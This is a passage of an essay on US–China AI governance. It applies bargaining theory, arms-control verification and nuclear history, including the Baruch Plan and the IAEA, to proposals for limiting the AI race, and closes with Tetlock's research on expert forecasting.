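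Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A country ahead in AI could offer its rival access to its best models, or ease its limits on chip exports in return for restraint. But chips are a source of power, so supplying them creates another commitment problem. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that neither seems to have wanted. American officials could reasonably fear that China would use better chips to drive a harder bargain next time.

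The danger also depends on how much a state would lose by falling behind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors disagree about a good deal, Fearon thinks that AI will not let any country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, falling behind is bad but not fatal, and the game's payoff of 0 for it is too low. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack anyway.

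### Bargaining at home and abroad at once

So far this section has treated each state as a single person with one set of preferences. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, objects that officials within a government disagree on nearly every important issue. He describes a leader as sitting at two tables, with foreign leaders at one and parties, ministries and interest groups at the other. He calls the deals that people at home would accept the leader's "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their leaders' win-sets overlap.

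Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. All three kept their main promises. Putnam found that in each government a minority had already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant throughout but privately favoured the stimulus. For AI, this suggests looking for officials in Beijing who want limits for their own reasons, and finding out what offer would help them.

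A leader can also break a promise without meaning to, because a legislature, army or successor refuses to go along, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Suppose Beijing is 80% sure that an American president sincerely intends to hold back, and 75% sure that a sincere president could get Congress and the companies to cooperate. The chance of American restraint is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, which is below the two-thirds threshold. Getting senators from both parties to endorse the deal before the president signs it would probably help more than trying to seem more sincere.

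One advantage of a small win-set is that a negotiator can say "I could never get that accepted at home". American negotiators used this argument with Panama in the 1970s, warning that any canal treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate. Dictatorships have something like ratification too. Japan's unelected military had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. The veto players discussed earlier decide what one country can do. In Putnam's model, a bargain has to satisfy the veto players on both sides, and neither side knows the other's very well.

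### Inspections that reveal too much

Two sincere leaders with firm support at home would still want to check on each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, can't be enough to explain them. A state can end other states' fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In their model, if inspections affected nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would see the cheating at once and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal.

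The obstacle to an agreement is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring a cheater takes a 60% chance of catching it, and the inspected state can safely allow inspections that give up to a 75% chance, an agreement is possible. If the technology then changes so that a cheater can succeed faster, deterrence may require an 80% chance, and no inspection system will satisfy both sides.

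The same trade-off appears in the stag hunt. Suppose that if the other side cheats, the early warning from inspections adds 1 to a state's payoff, but the secrets they expose subtract 2. Holding back alone is then worth −1 instead of 0. Before holding back itself, the state must now be three-quarters sure that the other side will too, up from two-thirds, even though the inspections were meant to build trust.

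Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, and the most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could watch from outside, which is unsurprising after the quarrels over test-ban inspections. These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Other scholars blame domestic politics for many of the same failures.

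AI looks like a hard case on this theory. The trade-off is worst for weapons that are small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian goods, and for sites that contain other secrets. A data centre may be used to train a chatbot one week and for military work the next. Some kinds of checks would probably expose much more information than others.

| Check | What it could show | What else it could reveal |
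|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | A very large data centre is running | Little that a rival can't already see |
| Counting the chips on site | How much computing power it has | Suppliers and weak points in security |
| Reading the chips' usage records | Whether a very large training run took place | Something about customers and research plans |
| Examining the code and the models | What the models can do | The company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps the army's |

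Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing nuclear material to be easier to verify than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production takes a few large plants, while many military bases could make the weapons. By the same reasoning, states should find it easier to limit very large training runs than what anyone does with a finished model. That advantage will shrink if developers learn to train powerful models on fewer chips or across many small sites. Engineers could help by building devices that confirm a run stayed under the limit and reveal nothing else, and this theory explains why diplomats should want them.

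In the 2025 volume, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This follows from Jervis's 1978 point that the security dilemma eases when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Companies might join to win government contracts, but it's less clear why an army would label the systems it most wants to hide.

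### The dispute over sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state close to controlling superintelligence would threaten the survival of every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project first, by means ranging from quietly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. If every state expects this, they argued, none will dare try to gain such control. They called this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it was already emerging. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, summarises the premise as the belief that the first state to reach superintelligence could use its lead to build ever stronger systems.

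The strategy is right that a declining state has a reason to attack before the balance shifts, as in Fearon's example. The difficulty is that the strategy treats this reason to attack as a source of stability.

Three RAND scholars, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), replied to the plan within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to a later defence of the plan, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. That article argues that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. Jervis would have recognised this exchange. Each side can sincerely describe its own threat as defensive, so it matters how the threat looks from Beijing.

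The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a nuclear power can retaliate after it detects an attack, whereas a saboteur has to detect that a rival's research is about to succeed and act before it does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Even fairly good intelligence might not be enough. Suppose one rival project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a spy agency raises the alarm for 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of its alarms would be genuine (0.045 out of 0.14). A government that acted on every alarm would attack about two ordinary projects for each dangerous one, and could start the war it was trying to prevent.

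Mueller's chapter in the 2025 volume sets out three ways to stop a rival from attacking an AI project: protect the project so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Retaliation is difficult because a victim may not know who caused an unexplained software failure. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses threats much more than reassurance, but scholars of deterrence have long argued that a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will keep it safe.

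The critics' alternatives have problems too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance, which again raises the question of how to verify them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become more resilient to whatever a rival's AI can do, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the game, this raises the payoff of being left behind, and the United States can do it without a rival's agreement. It does not address the risk that a state loses control of its own systems. The specialists also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before very powerful AI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, thinks that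 racing already makes companies careless. Hiring security scholars would have brought up the problem of false alarms before publication, though it would not have produced a single answer.

The theories above mostly take states and their interests as given and ask how they bargain, which some scholars think is the wrong place to start. Alexander Wendt, a leading critic of that approach, observed in 1995 that Americans find 500 British nuclear weapons less threatening than five North Korean ones, so how threatening a weapon seems depends on the relationship between the states. Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, finds the mainstream theories useful but argues that talk of AI as an existential threat also serves political and commercial purposes, such as raising money for military AI. Scholars in this tradition also study the people who supply data and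 labour for AI and those harmed by biased systems, hardly any of whom would appear in a game-theoretic model of Washington and Beijing. Burton's argument is a good reason to ask who gains when a government describes AI as a race, especially since that description may make the other side less likely to hold back. It doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated, because a threat can be real and still be useful to someone.

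### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario of how the world might handle advanced AI safely. The scenario depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. One of its authors, Ryan Greenblatt, had earlier guessed that the risk of an AI takeover was about 45% with roughly today's level of effort and about 7% with a strong, enforced agreement, though he now expects a smaller difference. If these guesses are right, diplomacy matters more than almost anything else in the plan.

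The political calendar is a problem for the deal because President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Either he makes the deal and a successor has to keep it, or the successor negotiates it in a hurry. A treaty would be harder to abandon than an executive agreement but would need the votes of those 67 senators.

The two governments have at least started talking. Their statements in 2026 came in several forms.

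| Date | Point | Source of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| September | A regular dialogue on AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | American announcement |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump, who gave no details |
| November | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary |

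Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) compares what each side said about the November summit in Shenzhen. The most specific commitment was on military decisions, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included it.

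Because of that omission, taking part in a decision could mean approving every strike, or approving a mission in which software then picks the targets. Generals can't follow wording they haven't been given, and inspectors can't check compliance with it. Neither leader would suffer much politically at home for ignoring the agreement, because each could deny having made it. Governments can put such commitments in writing when they want to. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries.

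Unwritten promises sometimes hold. In 1962 President Kennedy promised orally to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he did. But that was a single act that the Soviets could see for themselves, while a rule about how armies use software would have to last for decades and through several presidents. The incident channel may be the more useful result. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, although it won't reveal cheating, because a state that broke the rule would not report itself.

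### Why China expertise is a separate skill

A negotiator can learn from theory that it matters who in Beijing could block a deal, but identifying those people takes knowledge of China's political system. The Chinese military answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body, so a promise from the foreign ministry about weapons may not mean much. When the two countries held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Someone who knows the system would suspect from this that Beijing saw the meeting largely as part of its relationship with Washington, which game theory alone would not suggest.

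Interpreting China's proposals on AI takes knowledge of its language and its earlier statements. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a proposal about AI *anquan* may concern accidents, foreign hackers or the party's control over information. The phrase "always under human control" sounds like a concession in English, but China had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. A specialist would recognise it as an established position and check whether anything in the surrounding text was new.

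A negotiating team needs both kinds of knowledge, and people learn them separately. Fearon's model applies to any pair of countries, and someone can learn it without knowing Chinese. Learning to read party documents well takes years, but a fluent speaker may still fail to see that a rising power can't make its promises believable.

### Testing AI systems that advise diplomats

Governments are also starting to use AI for this kind of work. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that nobody has properly tested these systems, at least in public. They screened nearly 80,000 records of papers from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract. Most of the papers were about other subjects, and they identified only 12 that evaluated AI on foreign-policy tasks or simplified versions of them. They also examined 500 of the rejected records and found no clear cases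 among them. Twelve public papers is very few for systems that might advise a president in a crisis, though governments may have run secret tests.

They give three reasons why testing is hard. Diplomats can invent new options or change the rules, so a test can't list every possible move. The right answer is often unknown, because leaders hide their intentions and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. And governments want several things at once, such as security, trade and re-election, so people will disagree about what counts as good advice. A multiple-choice exam could easily reward a model for confidently picking one answer when an experienced diplomat would point out the trade-off.

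Pozniak and Sania propose dividing the work into small tasks that people can test separately, and leaving humans to put the results together. They work at Harvard's school of government, and are in effect arguing for more work for people like themselves. Still, it's hard to see who else could write the tests, because an engineer can measure whether a model gives the same answer twice but needs help judging whether the answer is good.

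Some useful tests would have clear answers. An examiner could give a model two language versions of an agreement that differ in one specification, and check whether it finds the difference. The scientists in Geneva took until late 1959 to find that kind of error in their 1958 report. Another test could supply the published American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit and ask which records the commitment on military decisions. Neither does, but a model that had read Bessent's remarks might well get this wrong.

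## What can historians add, and how do historical comparisons mislead?

Historians routinely check which document records a promise, who wrote it and who read it. AI policy needs some of this work because officials and campaigners keep comparing AI with older dangers. In September 2026, for example, a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI regulation like that of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Whether that comparison helps depends on what happened with nuclear weapons, which many people remember only in outline.

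### What people knew at the time

In January 1946, American military planners drew up a plan for a possible atomic war with the Soviet Union that targeted 17 cities and called for 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of that year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, blame the planners' error on secrecy. The military guarded the size of the stockpile so closely that its own planners didn't know it, and President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned it in 1947.

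Historians try to find out which papers reached whom, and when, so that they don't explain people's decisions by facts those people may not have known. For example, the size of the American atomic stockpile in 1946 is now easy to look up, and a reader might assume that American diplomats knew how few bombs their country had and acted accordingly.

Historians also ask what a document was for. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda for a meeting of foreign ministers in December 1945. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, but someone who had only the agenda might think the Soviets cared little about it.

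American policy in these years depended heavily on a guess about how long the Soviet programme would take. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said twenty years. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had written in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. They were only about a year off, since the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. At the time, though, people assumed that Groves had the most secret information, and the secrecy rules made it hard to argue with him. His estimate helps explain American caution in 1946, because a government that expects to be the only one with a weapon for twenty years has little reason to bargain it away.

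### Neustadt and May's method

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised presidents, and the historian Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Write down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear, and what people presume without evidence.
2. Take each past event that people compare it to, and list the likenesses and the differences. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) adds that a decision-maker should then work out what they imply, and do this for several past events.
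3. Trace the issue back to its beginning, with dates. Ask "what's the story?" before asking "what's the problem?"
4. Set out the options, then return to the presumptions and ask what new fact would make someone drop them.

One of their main cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. Early that year, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a type of flu virus normally found in pigs, and one died. Scientists thought the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

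| | What officials could have written down in March 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | One soldier had died, and others on the base had caught the virus |
| Unclear | How easily it spread, and how ill it would make most people |
| Presumed | A relative of the 1918 virus would kill like the 1918 virus, and people needed the vaccine as soon as it was ready |

A list of differences would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 lacked for treating the pneumonia that often followed flu. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, asked his colleagues what information would make them change their minds about vaccinating everyone. He suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a pandemic was clearly under way. But he spoke mildly and didn't press the point, and some of those present later barely remembered it. Neustadt and May built their fourth step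 around his question.

The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness. A historian should also be wary of calling the decision to vaccinate foolish in hindsight. If the virus had spread, a stored vaccine would have taken weeks to distribute, and people would have blamed Ford for the delay. Still, officials could easily have asked Alexander's question. They could have agreed in March to reconsider if no second outbreak appeared by the end of summer, and none did.

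The third step would have helped President Carter in 1979, when his administration announced that it had found a Soviet brigade in Cuba and treated it as a new provocation. The brigade had been there since the early 1960s. According to The New York Review of Books' review of the book, nobody senior had bothered to ask when the soldiers arrived. The row hurt a nuclear arms treaty then before the Senate, though the treaty might have failed anyway, since the Soviets invaded Afghanistan a few months later.

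### Did comparisons affect the decision to fight in Vietnam?

This work is worthwhile only if historical comparisons influence decisions. *Analogies at War* (Khong 1992) argues that they do, and that leaders don't just cite history afterwards to sell decisions they made for other reasons. The book examines the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South, using Khong's interviews with senior officials and then recently declassified government documents.

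| Comparison | What happened | What it suggested for Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and war came anyway | Resist early |
| Korea, 1950 | American troops saved the South, but China attacked when they neared its border | Fight, but escalate slowly |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Vietnamese forces defeated the French army | Outsiders may lose |

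The Korean comparison is the most revealing of the three. Fear of communism could explain why President Johnson fought in Vietnam, but it less easily explains why he rejected the heavier bombing that some of his generals wanted. The memory of China's intervention in Korea explains both. Officials also used the comparison in secret memos, where they had no public to persuade. That isn't conclusive, because officials also try to persuade each other, but it is hard to argue that they used the comparison only to justify decisions they had already made.

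George Ball, the under secretary of state, did much of what Neustadt and May later recommended. In October 1964 he wrote a long memo on how South Vietnam differed from South Korea. South Korea had a stable government, the North had openly invaded it, and American troops had fought there under a United Nations mandate. His colleagues read the memo and went ahead with the policy anyway. Khong uses research in psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly. People tend to notice superficial similarities first and then explain away whatever doesn't fit. A written list of differences therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, especially when its author is known to oppose the policy.

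### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), academics, technology company leaders and the UN secretary-general have all embraced the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the organisation that inspects chemical weapons, point out that governments have managed global risks before. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

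Neustadt and May would start by separating what is known about the present from what is unclear and what is presumed. A few companies are known to make most of the advanced chips used to train AI. It is unclear whether inspectors could check a data centre without learning its owner's secrets. Supporters of an agency usually presume that the danger will come from a few very large systems, and that governments will eventually be frightened enough to let inspectors in.

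*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the similarities and differences below come from that review.

| | Nuclear technology and AI | What it implies for an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Both have civilian and military uses | A total ban is unlikely, so states will want benefits in return for inspections |
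| Likeness | Both need something scarce: uranium or plutonium, and advanced chips | Inspectors could count chips and watch large data centres |
| Difference | Chips are not radioactive | Hidden sites are harder to find |
| Difference | A thief can copy a finished AI model at almost no cost | Counting chips won't stop the spread of models that already exist |
| Difference | Private companies build most advanced AI | The agency would depend on national laws that bind companies |
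| Difference | Everyone had seen Hiroshima, but governments disagree about AI's dangers | A smaller body may have to come first |

A smaller body, the UN's scientific panel on AI, first met in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares its task with those of scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity. The panel is meant to give governments evidence they can share, not to inspect anyone.

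Critics in the works Hatz reviewed say AI changes faster than an international body can respond, and that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that the checks focus on chips and engineers develop the methods in time.

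Hatz instead defends the comparison as useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Hatz adds that the comparison gives people words for strategic problems and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This defence is partly right, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to criticise, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. Hatz also left out work that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with nuclear history, which probably excluded some critics who think the comparison is a waste of time.

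The third step, tracing the history, shows that "an IAEA for AI" could mean several quite different things.

| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an international agency to share peaceful nuclear technology |
| 1957 | The agency opens, with few inspections |
| 1970 | A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons takes effect, and members without the bomb must accept inspections of all their nuclear material |
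| 1991 | After the Gulf War, inspectors discover that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had a secret weapons programme |
| 1997 | The agency adopts stronger inspection rules, which each country can choose whether to accept |

The International Atomic Energy Agency took forty years to develop its present powers, and anyone who admires them should mention that. People who cite Iraq to show that the agency is weak are describing it before the rules changed in 1997. An AI agency set up in 2028 and modelled on the IAEA of 1957 would mostly help countries use AI.

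For the last step, a planner could write down now which developments would change the verdict. The case for an agency that mainly counts chips would be weaker if developers could train the best models on far fewer chips, and stronger if a device could check training runs without exposing secrets.

The nuclear case may also get more attention than it deserves. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with inspection or monitoring requirements, compared with two major ones in other areas of arms control since the Second World War. Researchers study nuclear treaties partly because there are so many. Chemical weapons seem closer to AI in at least one respect, because inspectors have to visit ordinary private factories.

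### The Baruch Plan

The IAEA was a substitute for a much more ambitious plan. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting. Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen to present the American proposal, then changed it in ways that made it much harder for Moscow to accept. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered within days.

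| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | A UN authority runs all dangerous work | The same, but private firms mine and refine uranium | Ban atomic weapons |
| When America gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months |
| If a country cheats | Plants spread among countries, so that nobody has a head start | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | The country's own laws apply, and the veto stays |

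The main problem with the Baruch Plan was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the Americans' ignorance of how far Soviet research had got and of how much uranium the Soviets had. The plan required the Soviets to reveal this information before the United States gave up anything important. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended its chances.

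Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any one of which might have been enough. Stalin wanted his own bomb and would not allow foreign inspectors in. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack. Better organised policymaking would probably not have changed the result.

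They find it more surprising that the idea got as far as it did. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had officially proposed to give them up. Some hard-headed officials supported the proposal because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. Their support disappeared as soon as the talks stalled.

The scientists played a similar part here to the one they played at Geneva in 1958. Oppenheimer's technical knowledge was indispensable to the March plan. But the plan relied on "denaturing", treating nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, and other scientists soon said publicly that this was unreliable. The scientists were also slow to respond when Truman appointed Baruch, because none of them was close to the president. The diplomat George Kennan thought the scientists who campaigned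 were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

Some of the study's lessons go further than its evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, because they have less to lose by backing an idealistic policy. Their two examples are Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who called for international control just before retiring in September 1945, and James Byrnes, the secretary of state. They say that Byrnes was demoted in December 1945 and set up the Acheson committee as one of his final acts. But Byrnes stayed in office until January 1947, so only Stimson's case supports the lesson. They also write that Truman considered attacking the Soviet Union after its first hydrogen bomb test in 1953, but he was no longer president by then. Neither error affects their main argument, but a policy paper that repeated the advice about retiring officials would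 be passing on a mistake.

They acknowledge the larger limits of having one case and much more evidence about American decisions than Soviet ones. In response, they pay less attention to the final result and more to the many smaller decisions along the way, such as how officials reacted to a spy scandal or a new estimate. This helps because one negotiation contains dozens of these decisions, though these decisions all involve the same few people and the same rivalry.

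Other writers have been less careful about drawing a lesson from the result. In 1972 a congressional committee published the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* in the hope that it would help with the next round of missile talks. More recent writers use the same failure to give different advice about AI:

- Countries hate giving up sovereignty, so an agreement should make this politically easier (ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*).
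- A single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be less feasible than partial, targeted measures (*The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026)).
- A rival will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead (Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews).

All three fit what happened in 1946, so that case alone can't show which is right. A second case makes it possible to test them. The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the lead of five countries, and nearly every state has joined it. So a plan that preserves someone's lead can succeed, at least when the two strongest rivals are both among the leaders. That gives some reason for hope about an agreement between the United States and China, but much less reassurance to other countries.

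### Is AI more like the bomb or electricity?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the atomic bomb is the wrong model for AI. In 1946 it mattered enormously who had the bomb first. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which eventually change most industries. He argues that a country's rise depends on how widely it uses the new technology, and Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, summarizes the book the same way. The usual view is that a country becomes dominant by leading innovation in a few new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version, in which a great power rises through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

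Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions.

| Period | What the usual view emphasises | What Ding emphasises | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | British inventions in cotton and steam | Machinery spreading through British industry | Britain |
| About 1870–1914 | New industries such as chemicals, where Germany was very strong | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spreading through American factories | The United States |
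| About 1960–2000 | Japan's success in consumer electronics and memory chips | Computers spreading through the American economy | The United States |

Britain is the least useful case for choosing between the theories, because it was good at both inventing technologies and spreading them. Japan is the best test. The usual view implied that Japan would overtake the United States, and many Americans expected this in the 1980s, but it didn't happen.

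Ding attributes the difference largely to education. Countries did well when they trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt a technology to a particular factory or office, and connected them with the people at the frontier. Britain had many skilled mechanics, and American universities later trained mechanical engineers and then computer scientists. In a statistical comparison of rich countries, Ding also finds that those with better training in software engineering tended to adopt computers faster. For AI, this would make technical colleges more important to American power than a few months' lead in the best model. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding says that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

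Three cases are very few, and the winners differed from the losers in other ways. The United States in 1900 had a much larger population than Britain and abundant raw materials. Japan had a banking crisis in the 1990s that had little to do with computers. The statistics help, but they cover adoption, not the rise and fall of great powers, and adoption is only one step in the argument.

A more serious difficulty is that AI might spread much faster than electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors. An AI system can do some of the work of installing itself, and if AI does spread quickly, a lead of only a year could matter a lot. Ding's theory is also about economic power, so it explains little about a military breakthrough that works on the day it is ready, as the atomic bomb did.

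Policymakers have to decide which earlier technology each use of AI resembles. A system that helps hospitals schedule operations will probably spread gradually, as electricity did, while one that finds flaws in a rival's military networks may give its owner an immediate advantage. Someone who uses the same comparison for both is likely to overspend on the race with rivals or ignore it.

### Slow agreements and reluctant historians

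A historian of international law who also works testing AI models has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that many more people should start working on international AI governance soon, because international agreements are slow for reasons unrelated to AI. Nobody can force states to join or comply, and approval at home can fail, as when the Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles and the United States had to make a separate peace with Germany in 1921. Negotiations also compete with other crises for leaders' attention. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took nearly twelve years.

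These examples all support the argument, but there are counterexamples. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and by September 1987 governments had signed a treaty to cut the chemicals responsible. A shortage of researchers also may not be what slows agreements down. The Iran talks had plenty of experts, but the United States left the deal three years after agreeing to it because it had elected a different president.

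The Baruch Plan is better evidence for the historian. Secrecy kept almost everyone from thinking about international control until after Hiroshima, and officials then produced plans with obvious flaws in a few months. A few dozen people who had spent years on the subject might have caught the mistake about denaturing, or told Baruch that his fight over the veto was pointless, since other countries could only respond to a violation by going to war or doing nothing. They could have produced a better plan, but if Zaidi and Dafoe are right about Stalin, it would still have failed.

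Many historians would turn down this work. They spend years learning how much depended on one person's illness or one badly translated telegram, and they dislike being asked to reduce 1914 to three lessons. Their reluctance is reasonable, but it doesn't stop others from using history. Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam to Korea whether or not historians approved, and AI campaigners will go on comparing AI to the atomic bomb.

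A historian can help without offering lessons. An AI policy group that relies on a historical comparison could pay a specialist to spend a week marking errors in the draft, which would have caught the one about Byrnes. The group should also decide which cases to study before it looks at how they turned out, so that it doesn't pick only those that fit its argument. To find comparisons for an AI agency, it might list every treaty since 1945 that lets foreign inspectors into private companies, including obscure ones, and only then ask which of them worked.

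## Do experts on politics judge better than other people?

An organisation can test a specialist's judgement by writing down their predictions and comparing them with what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this with hundreds of experts on politics, and the results are the strongest objection to hiring them. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. They couldn't all be right, and nobody was tracking whose forecasts were accurate.

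### Twenty years of predictions

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the number of predictions they made by 2003 at more than 82,000, while others, including the online magazine Cato Unbound, give 28,000. The counts probably differ because experts usually rated three possible outcomes for each question, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. A question might ask whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

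The experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields, so Tetlock could compare, for example, a specialist on the Soviet Union with a specialist on Canada who knew Soviet politics mainly from the newspapers. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates who had read a short briefing, and several mechanical rules. One rule gave every outcome an equal chance, and others assumed the recent past would continue.

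The experts easily beat the undergraduates. But specialists did hardly better in their own fields than experts from elsewhere, and simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue beat both, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. It made almost no difference whether a forecaster had a doctorate, had worked in government or had seen classified information. This suggests that neither academic knowledge nor practical political experience does much to make someone a good forecaster.

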